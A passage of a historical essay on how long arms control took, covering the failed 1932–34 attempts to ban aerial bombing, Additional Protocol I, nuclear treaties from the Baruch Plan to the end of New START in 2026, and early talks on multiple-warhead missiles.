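The League of Nations opened its disarmament conference in Geneva on 2 February 1932. Its Air Commission first tried to decide which aircraft were offensive weapons. In May, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932), it concluded that all of them could be, and it rejected by 22 votes to seven a German motion to class all military aviation as offensive and abolish it or place it under international control. The Treaty of Versailles had already taken away Germany's air force, so under abolition Germany would have given up nothing and its neighbours would have been reduced to the same level.

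Civil aviation was a harder problem because arming a civil aircraft was enough to turn it into a military one, as the French delegation pointed out in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals on the Internationalisation* (1932). If every state scrapped its bombers, the country with the most airliners would have the strongest air force. France proposed that international bodies should own all large transport aircraft, that the League should have the right to requisition them, and that states should keep only smaller civil aircraft.

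On 23 July 1932 the conference resolved to prohibit air attack on civilians absolutely. It also resolved to abolish all bombing between the parties, provided they agreed to limit military aircraft and control civil ones. In *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (1932), the Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought the ban on attacking civilians would be easy to draft. But he advised taking up abolition first, because he thought the civilian rule would remain theoretical unless states either abolished bombing or confined it to military objectives.

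In November the British politician Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through", in a speech reprinted in CSIS's *A Fear for the Future* (2020). He said that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from being bombed, and that the only defence was to kill more women and children, more quickly, than the enemy. *World police for world peace* (2009) notes that he did not ask for more bombers. He spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing the world's air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

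Britain presented a full draft treaty on 16 March 1933. Article 34 of the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933) would have abolished bombing from the air "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions". The abolition of military aircraft would depend on effective supervision of civil aviation, which a permanent commission was to work out. In the meantime, Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States would each reduce their military aeroplanes to 500 and dispose of nearly all those weighing more than three tons empty.

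The exception for "police purposes" mainly served Britain. The Royal Air Force bombed rebellious communities in Iraq and on the frontiers of India, and the government had told Parliament in July 1932 that Britain relied on aircraft for such work more than any other power (Hansard, 1932). The draft passed its first reading in May 1933, but the press report *To Abolish Bombing* describes strong objections to the exception. Delegates asked sarcastically why remote regions should enjoy the fruits of civilisation when people nearer the capital did not. The Chinese delegate, Wellington Koo, spoke of what China had suffered in foreign air raids.

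The talks got no further. Germany, under Hitler since January, left the conference in October 1933. In May 1934 the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, told the Commons that the conference had not looked at the air articles in detail since the first reading (Hansard, 1934). Arthur Henderson, the conference's president, took a last version of the articles to Paris that exempted colonial policing and the bombing of submarines. Time reported that the French foreign minister, Louis Barthou, was not impressed, and that French bombers could reach Berlin or Rome in less than four hours. Germany announced in March 1935 that it had an air force again, and that June the British minister Anthony Eden saw no useful purpose in pressing for new talks (Hansard, 1935).

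### The bombing of cities

On 1 September 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt asked the governments at war not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed, provided their enemies did the same. German aircraft bombed Warsaw that month. In western Europe the restraint lasted until May 1940.

Accuracy did much to decide what came next. In August 1941 a British study of bombing photographs, the Butt Report, found that only one in three of the crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Bomber Command could not do at night what the 1923 draft required. In February 1942 the government directed it to aim at the morale of the civilian population, and industrial workers in particular. Historians' estimates of the deaths vary, and these are typical figures:

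| Attack | Date | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | 14 May 1940 | about 850 |
| The Blitz on Britain | September 1940 to May 1941 | about 43,000 |
| Hamburg | July to August 1943 | about 37,000 |
| Dresden | February 1945 | about 25,000 |
| Tokyo | 9–10 March 1945 | 80,000 to 100,000 |

In one night over Tokyo, American bombers killed more than fifty times as many people as German air raids killed in Britain during the entire First World War.

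### Additional Protocol I

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect civilians mainly once they are in enemy hands, and contain little on bombing. The International Committee of the Red Cross drafted rules on attacks in 1956, but governments did not pursue them, partly because they would have restricted nuclear weapons. A diplomatic conference met in Geneva in February 1974 and adopted Additional Protocol I to the Conventions in June 1977. States began signing it on 12 December.

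The protocol requires attackers to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and to direct attacks only at military objectives, defined as objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Attacking even a lawful target is forbidden if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage the attacker expects. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and give effective warning where circumstances permit. The protocol also forbids treating separate military targets in a city as a single target, which is how air staffs had justified much of the area bombing of the Second World War.

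More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, though several military powers joined late: China in 1983, the Soviet Union in 1989, Britain in 1998 and France in 2001. The United States signed in 1977 but has not ratified. President Ronald Reagan declined to send the protocol to the Senate in 1987, mainly because he thought some provisions gave legal standing to irregular fighters and terrorists. The American armed forces accept many of the targeting rules as customary law. India, Pakistan, Iran, Israel and Turkey are also outside the treaty. Britain and France ratified on the understanding that its new rules do not apply to nuclear weapons, the most destructive means of attacking a city.

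The protocol regulates targets because a ban on aircraft was no longer a serious possibility. By 1977 every large armed force depended on aircraft, and the same aeroplane could attack a tank column or a block of flats. A rule about targets let air forces keep their bombers, and it applies to missiles and drones without revision, much as the general purpose criterion applies to new poisons. Area bombing with conventional bombs was also worth much less to the great powers in 1977 than in 1942. Guided bombs, which American crews used in Vietnam, could hit a single bridge, and nuclear weapons had replaced area bombing as the way to threaten whole cities.

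### Why it took so long

One explanation for the gap is that states with bombers found them too useful to give up. This closely fits what happened in 1899, when the powers accepted a ban while balloons were useless, and in 1907, when the leaders in airships refused one. Britain is harder to explain, because in 1932 it had a substantial air force and one of its leading politicians still spoke in favour of abolition. The explanation still holds if the value of bombers to a state is what it could do with them minus what other states could do to it with theirs. London was within easy reach of the Continent, and Britain had more to fear from bombing than most. The exception it insisted on allowed the bombing of people who could not bomb back. Scovill finds that using bombing as a cheap form of control in the Middle East and on the Indian frontier helped the Royal Air Force survive the budget cuts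 of the 1920s as a separate service. Simon told the Commons that the exception created no difficulty in the negotiations. That is hard to reconcile with the reaction in Geneva, but the exception may not have decided the outcome, since Germany's departure and the dispute over civil aircraft would probably have been enough to prevent an agreement.

The other explanation is that nobody could separate bombers from airliners. That worry was sound, since the Junkers 52, the standard airliner of Germany's Lufthansa, flew as a bomber in the Spanish Civil War and took part in the destruction of Guernica in 1937. Governments also had good commercial reasons to resist controls. The American delegate in Geneva, Hugh Gibson, called them neither feasible nor desirable for a country in the position of the United States, according to the Press Association's *Regulation of Aviation*. Baldwin told the Commons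 that international control must not hamper the development of aviation (Hansard, 1933).

Civil aviation was an obstacle only to abolishing bombers, because a rule about targets requires no inspection of airliners. The 1923 draft allowed states to convert civil aircraft into military ones on their own territory, and governments still ignored it. In 1925 they banned the use of gas without restricting the chemical industry. After 1945 heavy bombers looked increasingly unlike airliners, which should have made a ban easier to check, but no ban followed. Civil aviation therefore helps explain why abolition failed in Geneva, but the usefulness of bombing better explains the 54 years between the draft rules of 1923 and the protocol of 1977.

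### Dates and lags

The lags below are counted from the introduction of aerial bombing on 1 November 1911, when an aeroplane first dropped bombs in war. Counting from the French airship trials of 1905 would add about six years to them. The 1899 declaration came 12 years and 3 months before the 1911 raid, which makes its lag negative, but it had expired 6 years and 2 months before the raid.

| Stage | Ban on bombing | Rule on targets (Additional Protocol I) |
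|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1 November 1911 | 1 November 1911 |
| First formal proposal after introduction | 1932, Geneva conference | February 1923, draft Hague rules |
| Start of serious negotiation | 2 February 1932 | 20 February 1974 |
| Signature | none | 12 December 1977 |
| Entry into force | none | 7 December 1978 |
| Waiting time | 20 years 3 months | 62 years 3 months |
| Negotiating time | talks failed | 3 years 10 months |
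| Lag | open, 115 years by December 2026 | 66 years 1 month |

Counting the negotiation of the target rule from the Geneva conference of 1932, which also took up attacks on civilians, would be misleading because the talks stopped in 1934 and the delegates of 1974 worked from a new text. It would put the waiting time at 20 years and the negotiating time at almost 46. The United States, which has the world's most powerful air force, has not ratified the protocol, so its lag on the target rule has not ended either.

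## Nuclear weapons: eighteen years to the first treaty

The United States tested the first nuclear device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and dropped bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. On 14 June 1946, less than eleven months after the test, it offered to give up the weapon if other countries accepted international control of atomic energy. The offer failed, and the first treaty to restrict nuclear weapons came only in August 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 32,000 warheads between them.

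### The Baruch Plan

President Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers called for international control of atomic energy in November 1945. A month later the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on the subject, on condition that the commission answered on security matters to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. An American panel, in which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer took the lead, then drew up a plan that relied less on inspectors than on an international body that would run the dangerous parts of the industry. Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, and Baruch added punishments for violators.

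In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, manage every plant that made bomb material in dangerous quantities, and own the output. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives, but states could run research reactors and other harmless installations under its licence. Any dangerous plant outside the Authority's hands would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls were working.

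Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. He reasoned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left no time for long debate. The Soviet Union was usually in the minority at the United Nations, and the veto was its main protection against being outvoted.

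The order of the steps was just as contentious. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that would first ban making, possessing or using nuclear weapons and only then consider how to check compliance. This order required the Americans to disarm before anyone could tell whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had its bombs. In 1946 nobody had a sequence that avoided both risks.

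In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned Soviet leaders that they seemed to oppose the whole idea of control, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary on documents from Stalin's files. In November Stalin approved a proposal for inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet veto would presumably still have applied. The commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Security Council also had to agree.

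Better terms probably would not have helped. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, an official history, calls the exchange "a debate in name only", since neither side changed its position in six months. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Americans were bringing their troops home from Europe and saw the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army. Baruch had said that another country might need several years to make a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, a little over three years after his speech.

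### What both sides built

| Date | Event | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | First test and first use | 2 | 0 |
| 1949 | First Soviet test | 170 | 1 |
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 28,133 | 4,238 |
| 1972 | First limits on missile launchers | 26,516 | 14,478 |
| Peak | | 31,255 (1967) | 45,000 (1986) |

The American figures are official year-end counts, and those from 1963 on are listed in the U.S. government's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2014). The Soviet figures are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen that appear in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. They are less certain, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) put the Soviet peak at a little over 40,700.

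The world's nuclear stockpile grew fastest after diplomats had started to negotiate. By Norris and Kristensen's estimates, it more than tripled during the test ban talks, from 10,713 warheads in 1958 to 33,977 in 1963, when the talks produced a treaty. The American stockpile shrank by 15 per cent between 1967 and 1972, before any treaty limited numbers, because the armed forces retired older weapons faster than they added new ones.

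Many more nuclear warheads have been built than existed in any one year. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that about 125,000 were built between 1945 and 2013, about 97 per cent of them by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia.

### Bravo and the first calls to stop testing

Abolition of nuclear weapons stayed on the United Nations agenda without result, and in the 1950s governments took up the smaller aim of ending nuclear tests. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The test, called Bravo, released 15 megatons, about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and far more than its designers had predicted. An analysis for the American armed forces found that the fallout had made some 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life, according to declassified documents described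 in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Radioactive ash fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died that September.

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on testing a month after the Bravo test. In May President Dwight Eisenhower told his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he was drawn to a moratorium. But the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the weapons, denied that fallout did any harm. Its chairman and senior Pentagon officials wanted to continue testing to keep the American lead, and Eisenhower did not overrule them.

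The Soviet Union made the first test ban proposal by a nuclear power in May 1955, as part of a general disarmament plan that also required all foreign military bases to close. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, regard the proposals of those years as mostly propaganda, and this one was certain to fail because American troops were in Europe to defend West Germany and other allies. Eisenhower endorsed a test ban in 1957 but tied it to inspections and to a halt in the production of bomb material, which the Soviet Union was equally sure to refuse. Britain and the United States insisted until March 1959 that a test ban be part of a wider disarmament agreement, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Test ban talks had begun five months earlier.

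### Nearly five years of talks about inspection

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if others did. Eisenhower first wanted to know whether anyone could detect cheating, and that summer experts from both blocs met in Geneva to study the question. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five. They did not settle who would work at the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year, and on 31 October 1958 American, British and Soviet negotiators began negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva.

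The difficulty was telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake. New American data from underground tests in the autumn of 1958 seemed to show that the experts had been too optimistic and that a treaty would need many more inspections. When the American delegation presented the findings in January 1959, the Soviet delegation called them a diversion and wanted to keep to the experts' report. The Soviet side was right to doubt the numbers. Burr and Montford explain that the US Air Force office that produced them had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and that its work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the mistake.

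Eisenhower also hoped that inspectors would open up Soviet society. Khrushchev feared that they would, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the country was. American officials talked in 1959 of a hundred inspections a year, later of twenty, then of eight to ten, and President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet Union offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and offered two or three again at the end of 1962.

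The treaty that was finally signed had been on offer for most of this time. On 13 April 1959 Eisenhower proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect without inspectors. Khrushchev refused and held out for a ban on all tests. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, made a similar offer in September 1961, and Khrushchev refused again. Negotiators spent the four years after the first offer trying and failing to agree on a broader ban.

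By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed to forbid all but small underground tests. Only the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on the small tests were left to settle at a summit in Paris. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed. Khrushchev broke the existing test moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The United States resumed underground tests that month and atmospheric tests the following April. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, a record.

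### Ten days in Moscow

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two governments close to war. In December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept a few inspections after all, but they still could not agree on how many. In the spring of 1963 Khrushchev accepted an American and British proposal to send senior envoys to Moscow. On 10 June Kennedy gave a speech calling for an easing of tensions, and Khrushchev praised it as the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July Khrushchev gave up his demand for a complete ban and withdrew his offer of inspections.

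Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, had instructions to seek the widest ban possible. At their first meeting, on 15 July, Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection and compared American promises not to spy to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon. The negotiators turned at once to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and finished the text on 25 July. The three governments signed it on 5 August 1963. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

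The ten days understate the difficulty, because the envoys left out the hard question, which had already taken up almost five years. It is hard to say how much the missile crisis contributed. Kimball and Boese write that both sides were eager to ease tensions after it, which fits the friendlier letters and speeches, but the deadlock over inspections lasted eight months after the crisis. Two other changes probably mattered. The United States and the Soviet Union had just carried out more than 200 tests in two years, so each had less to gain from further atmospheric explosions. Khrushchev was also quarrelling with Mao Zedong, and Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted a popular treaty that would isolate China, which was preparing its first test.

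### What the treaty allowed

The treaty still allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris left the testing state's territory (Atomic Archive, *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*). Kennedy had to promise the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, an aggressive underground programme in return for their support for the treaty in the Senate. Testing went on for about three more decades, and both superpowers tested more after the treaty than before it. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

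The treaty reduced fallout, which the public had feared most, but Kimball and Boese argue that this also weakened the pressure for a complete ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did not open for signature until 1996, and it has still not entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. If they are right, the 1963 treaty helped delay the complete ban that campaigners had originally wanted.

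### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the limits of 1972

Kennedy also hoped the test ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he said that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. The Soviet Union was most concerned about West Germany getting them, and disliked an American plan for a nuclear fleet that European allies would help run. After Washington dropped the plan in the mid-1960s, the two governments could work on a common treaty text. The United States presented a draft in August 1965, both governments presented identical drafts in August 1967, and states began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968.

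The treaty let the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, but they promised not to pass them on or help others make them. All other parties promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civilian reactors and fuel. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI committed all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and also built them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, though American security guarantees to allies such as West Germany and Japan probably deserve part of the credit.

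This rule constrained the existing nuclear powers very little, since they mostly did not want to do what it prohibited. Limits on their own forces took longer. President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range bombers and missiles in January 1964, when the United States was far ahead. The Soviet Union declined, but became interested once it had nearly caught up. The two governments announced talks in the summer of 1968 but postponed them when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia that August. Negotiations began in Helsinki on 17 November 1969.

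Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years, at 1,054 on land for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, with separate ceilings for submarines. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted each side to two sites, later one, for shooting down incoming missiles. The negotiators worried about defences because a country that thought it could stop an attack might be less afraid to start a war, and because the other side would respond by building more missiles. The two governments could check both agreements by satellite, so they avoided the argument over inspectors that had held up the test ban. The Interim Agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and Norris and Kristensen estimate that the Soviet warhead stockpile tripled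 between 1972 and 1986.

### The missile crisis

The most dangerous episode of the lag came in 1962, seventeen years into it. The Soviet Union then had at most a few dozen missiles on its own territory that could reach the United States. Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for that weakness and partly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion. An American U-2 photographed the launch sites on 14 October. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to bomb the sites and invade, but Kennedy instead announced a naval blockade on 22 October. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

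Both leaders showed restraint. Kennedy took the slower option against military advice. His advisers had agreed that he should retaliate if a U-2 was shot down, but he did not do so when a Soviet missile killed the pilot of one over Cuba on 27 October. Khrushchev kept his ships from challenging the blockade and accepted a settlement that looked like a defeat because the promise about Turkey stayed secret.

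But neither leader was in full control. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired at the U-2 without permission from Moscow. On the same day, another U-2 strayed over the Soviet Far East. In the Atlantic, American destroyer crews dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the exhausted captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. Other veterans dispute parts of this account. Soviet forces in Cuba also had roughly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons, and the American officers who recommended an invasion did not know about most of them.

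Restraint explains why neither leader chose war, but luck seems a better explanation for why the incidents neither had ordered led to nothing worse. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, came to the same view after learning about the short-range weapons thirty years later.

It is less clear that a treaty would have helped. If the 1963 test ban had existed a year earlier, it would not have stopped the Soviet Union from putting missiles in Cuba. A treaty limiting both sides to similar forces might have removed one of Khrushchev's motives, but the United States had a large lead and no reason to give it up. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive during the crisis, and eight months later, in June 1963, their governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow.

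### Did deterrence keep the peace?

Some scholars think the lack of treaties mattered little because nuclear weapons made war between their owners too dangerous to start. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, the best-known defender of this view, argued in 1981 that even a gradual spread of the weapons might make the world more peaceful. The first eighteen years offer some support for his view, since the superpowers went through crises over Berlin and Cuba without a treaty and without fighting each other. The agreements they then signed restricted things they could do without, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing under them.

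Mueller, who questioned whether gas is worse than other weapons, gives a different reason for doubting that treaties mattered. He argues that leaders who remembered the Second World War did not want another, with or without nuclear weapons. If he is right, deterrence also gets too much credit for preventing another world war.

Neither account deals with accidents. A threat of retaliation deters people who weigh the consequences, and a submarine captain under depth-charge attack may not. The peaceful record is also weaker evidence than it looks. At an annual risk of 1 per cent, the chance of getting through eighteen years without nuclear war would have been 83 per cent, and at 3 per cent it would have been 58 per cent. Over the 81 years since 1945, the figures are about 44 and 8 per cent. The record therefore counts against an annual risk of 3 per cent but is compatible with 1 per cent, which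 few people would call safe.

Treaties could also support deterrence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty deliberately kept both countries open to retaliation, and satellite monitoring under the 1972 agreements gave each side a better idea of what weapons the other had. If deterrence kept the peace, these agreements may have made it steadier, though nobody can measure by how much.

### The end of New START

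Later agreements went further than those of 1972. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a whole class of missiles, and START, signed in 1991, cut long-range forces. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Stockpiles fell sharply in these decades. The American stockpile was down to 3,748 warheads by September 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2024). That was 88 per cent below its peak. However, Kristensen and Norris point out that the treaties did not require states to destroy warheads and did not limit those in storage.

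The numerical limits have since disappeared. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 but said it would respect the treaty's limits. New START expired on 5 February 2026, fifteen years after it entered into force. Lewis and Stein (2026), in the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor.

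That discussion has produced no new limits. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the old ceilings for another year if the United States did the same. The United States did not take up the offer and wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a Russian newspaper article published six months after the expiry. In July Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva said that the United States was ready to return stored warheads to its missiles and refit some bombers for nuclear weapons, according to Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026), a Russian state media report. This is a Russian account of American policy, but both countries do have stored warheads that they could load onto existing missiles.

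At the end of September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that arms control talks with the US should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). New START took less than a year to negotiate, but its negotiators could build on an earlier treaty's rules, and Russia was not then at war in Ukraine. On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, and they announced no negotiations on arsenals (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has always refused to join such negotiations, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

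### Dates and lags

All three lags below run from the first test, on 16 July 1945.

| Stage | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Agreements of 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formal proposal | May 1955 | 1958, by Ireland | January 1964 |
| Start of serious negotiation | 31 October 1958 | August 1965 | 17 November 1969 |
| Signature | 5 August 1963 | 1 July 1968 | 26 May 1972 |
| Entry into force | 10 October 1963 | 5 March 1970 | 3 October 1972 |
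| Waiting time | 13 years 3 months | 20 years 1 month | 24 years 4 months |
| Negotiating time | 4 years 9 months | 2 years 10 months | 2 years 6 months |
| Lag | 18 years | 22 years 11 months | 26 years 10 months |

When the Baruch Plan was presented in 1946, only one country had nuclear weapons and neither side bargained. Counting the plan as the start of negotiation would turn almost all of every lag into negotiating time. Nobody was testing in Antarctica when the Antarctic Treaty of December 1959 banned nuclear explosions there. Counting that treaty as the first would shorten the first lag to a little over fourteen years. The 1972 agreements limited missiles and missile defences rather than warheads, so one could also measure their lag from the first test of an intercontinental missile, in August 1957, which gives 14 years and 9 months.

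After 81 years, the states that have nuclear weapons still have not accepted a ban on possessing them. Most of the world's states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, and it entered into force in 2021, but none of the nuclear-armed states has joined it. The test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty remain in force, but the United States and Russia have had no agreed limit on the size of their arsenals since February 2026.

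## Multiple-warhead missiles: a weapon that outran talks already under way

The launcher freeze of 1972 left the United States and the Soviet Union free to put more warheads on each missile. The United States was already doing so. It had first tested multiple-warhead missiles in August 1968 and deployed them in June 1970, seven months after talks on limiting long-range nuclear forces had opened. In 1991 the two governments signed the first limit on these warheads that went on to take effect.

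### One missile against several silos

The first intercontinental missiles carried one warhead each. By the early 1960s engineers could put a cluster of warheads on a missile, but the whole cluster fell on a single target. A missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) can hit several targets. Its last stage, the "space bus", releases the warheads one after another towards widely separated targets, according to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969).

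Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the missile inside. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires all its missiles first destroys about 70 enemy missiles, leaving it with none and its enemy with 30. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo by firing only 67 missiles. That destroys about 91 enemy missiles, leaving the attacker with 33 and its enemy with nine. Each government would know that the other could gain this advantage by striking first, so in a crisis each would have a reason to fire before it lost its own missiles.

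The example leaves out submarines and bombers, which could still retaliate, so it overstates what an attacker would gain. The worry was still real. Kieninger (2016) reports in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* that in 1969 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that 400 Soviet SS-9 missiles with eight warheads each could send 3,200 warheads against the American Minuteman silos. That was about three for every silo.

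The Pentagon gave a different reason for building MIRVs, which was to get past the missile defences the Soviet Union had begun to build around Moscow. President Lyndon Johnson authorised the programme in January 1965. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told a House subcommittee that one defensive explosion could destroy several warheads flying close together, so designers had to spread them out. He maintained that American MIRVs were too small to threaten Soviet silos. Critics answered that existing missiles could already overwhelm the Moscow defences, and that other Pentagon officials were talking about making the new submarine missile, Poseidon, accurate enough to hit "hard targets".

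### What satellites and radars could see

Each country could watch the other's missile tests from a distance and see several warheads come down, but it could not see how many warheads sat on a missile inside a closed silo. A ban was therefore fairly easy to check as long as neither side had finished testing, because no government would rely on an unproven weapon. After the tests, a country could replace single warheads with multiple ones out of sight, and its rival would have to assume that it had.

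In October 1969, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs found that neither side had finished testing, which it called the "point of no return." A Pentagon memorandum published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, had made the same argument before the talks began. Once testing ended, only very intrusive inspections on the ground could verify a ban on multiple-warhead missiles.

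A test ban had weaknesses too. Witnesses told the subcommittee that the Soviet Union might test a MIRV missile with only one warhead aboard, launch from deep inside its territory, or hide the warheads from radar in clouds of metal strips. The subcommittee thought extra rules on missile launches could deal with this. It was also hard to define a MIRV. From mid-1968 the Soviet Union tested an SS-9 with several warheads, which some Pentagon officials considered effectively a MIRV. Richard Helms, the CIA director, disagreed, and History News Network's *The Appalling Story of the Nixon Administration’s Decision to Bully the CIA* describes how the White House pressed him to soften his agency's estimates. Most witnesses wanted a ban to cover every test with more than one warhead, which would have made the distinction unnecessary.

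### August 1968 to June 1970

In June 1968 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told Johnson that his government was ready to discuss strategic arms. Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to accept a MIRV ban but kept it out of the American position to avoid a fight with the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Chiefs approved that position after the first MIRV flight test, on 16 August. On 20 August Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson postponed the talks. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who helped prepare them, believed that Johnson and Rusk would otherwise have been ready to propose a ban on both MIRVs and missile defences.

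In November the outgoing defence secretary, Clark Clifford, predicted that the change of president could delay the talks by a year, and it did. The tests continued while Richard Nixon's officials worked out a new position. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven Minuteman missiles with MIRVs and planned 21 more flights within a year. Gerard Smith, who led the arms control agency and would lead the delegation, proposed that both sides "stop where we are", with no new launchers, missile defences or MIRVs. Nixon did not let him present the plan to the Soviet Union.

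When the talks finally opened in November 1969, Smith had no authority to raise MIRVs or even to ask what the Soviet delegation thought of them. The Soviet side did not raise them either. Smith suspected that the Soviets were waiting for Congress to force the Americans to speak first.

Congress was pushing for a halt. In the House, 113 members had sponsored resolutions for a joint halt to testing and deployment. On 9 April 1970, a week before the second round of talks, the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend the deployment of new strategic weapons. Two Republicans, John Sherman Cooper and Edward Brooke, had written it, and the Democratic leadership supported it (Congressional Record, 1970). The resolution did not bind the president, and only one of the four negotiating positions that Nixon had asked for in March banned MIRVs (Office of the Historian, *National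 Security Decision Memorandum 49*).

Both delegations nevertheless proposed a ban in Vienna that April, on terms that did not fit together:

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight testing | banned | allowed |
| Production | allowed | banned |
| Deployment | banned | banned |
| On-site inspection | required | none |

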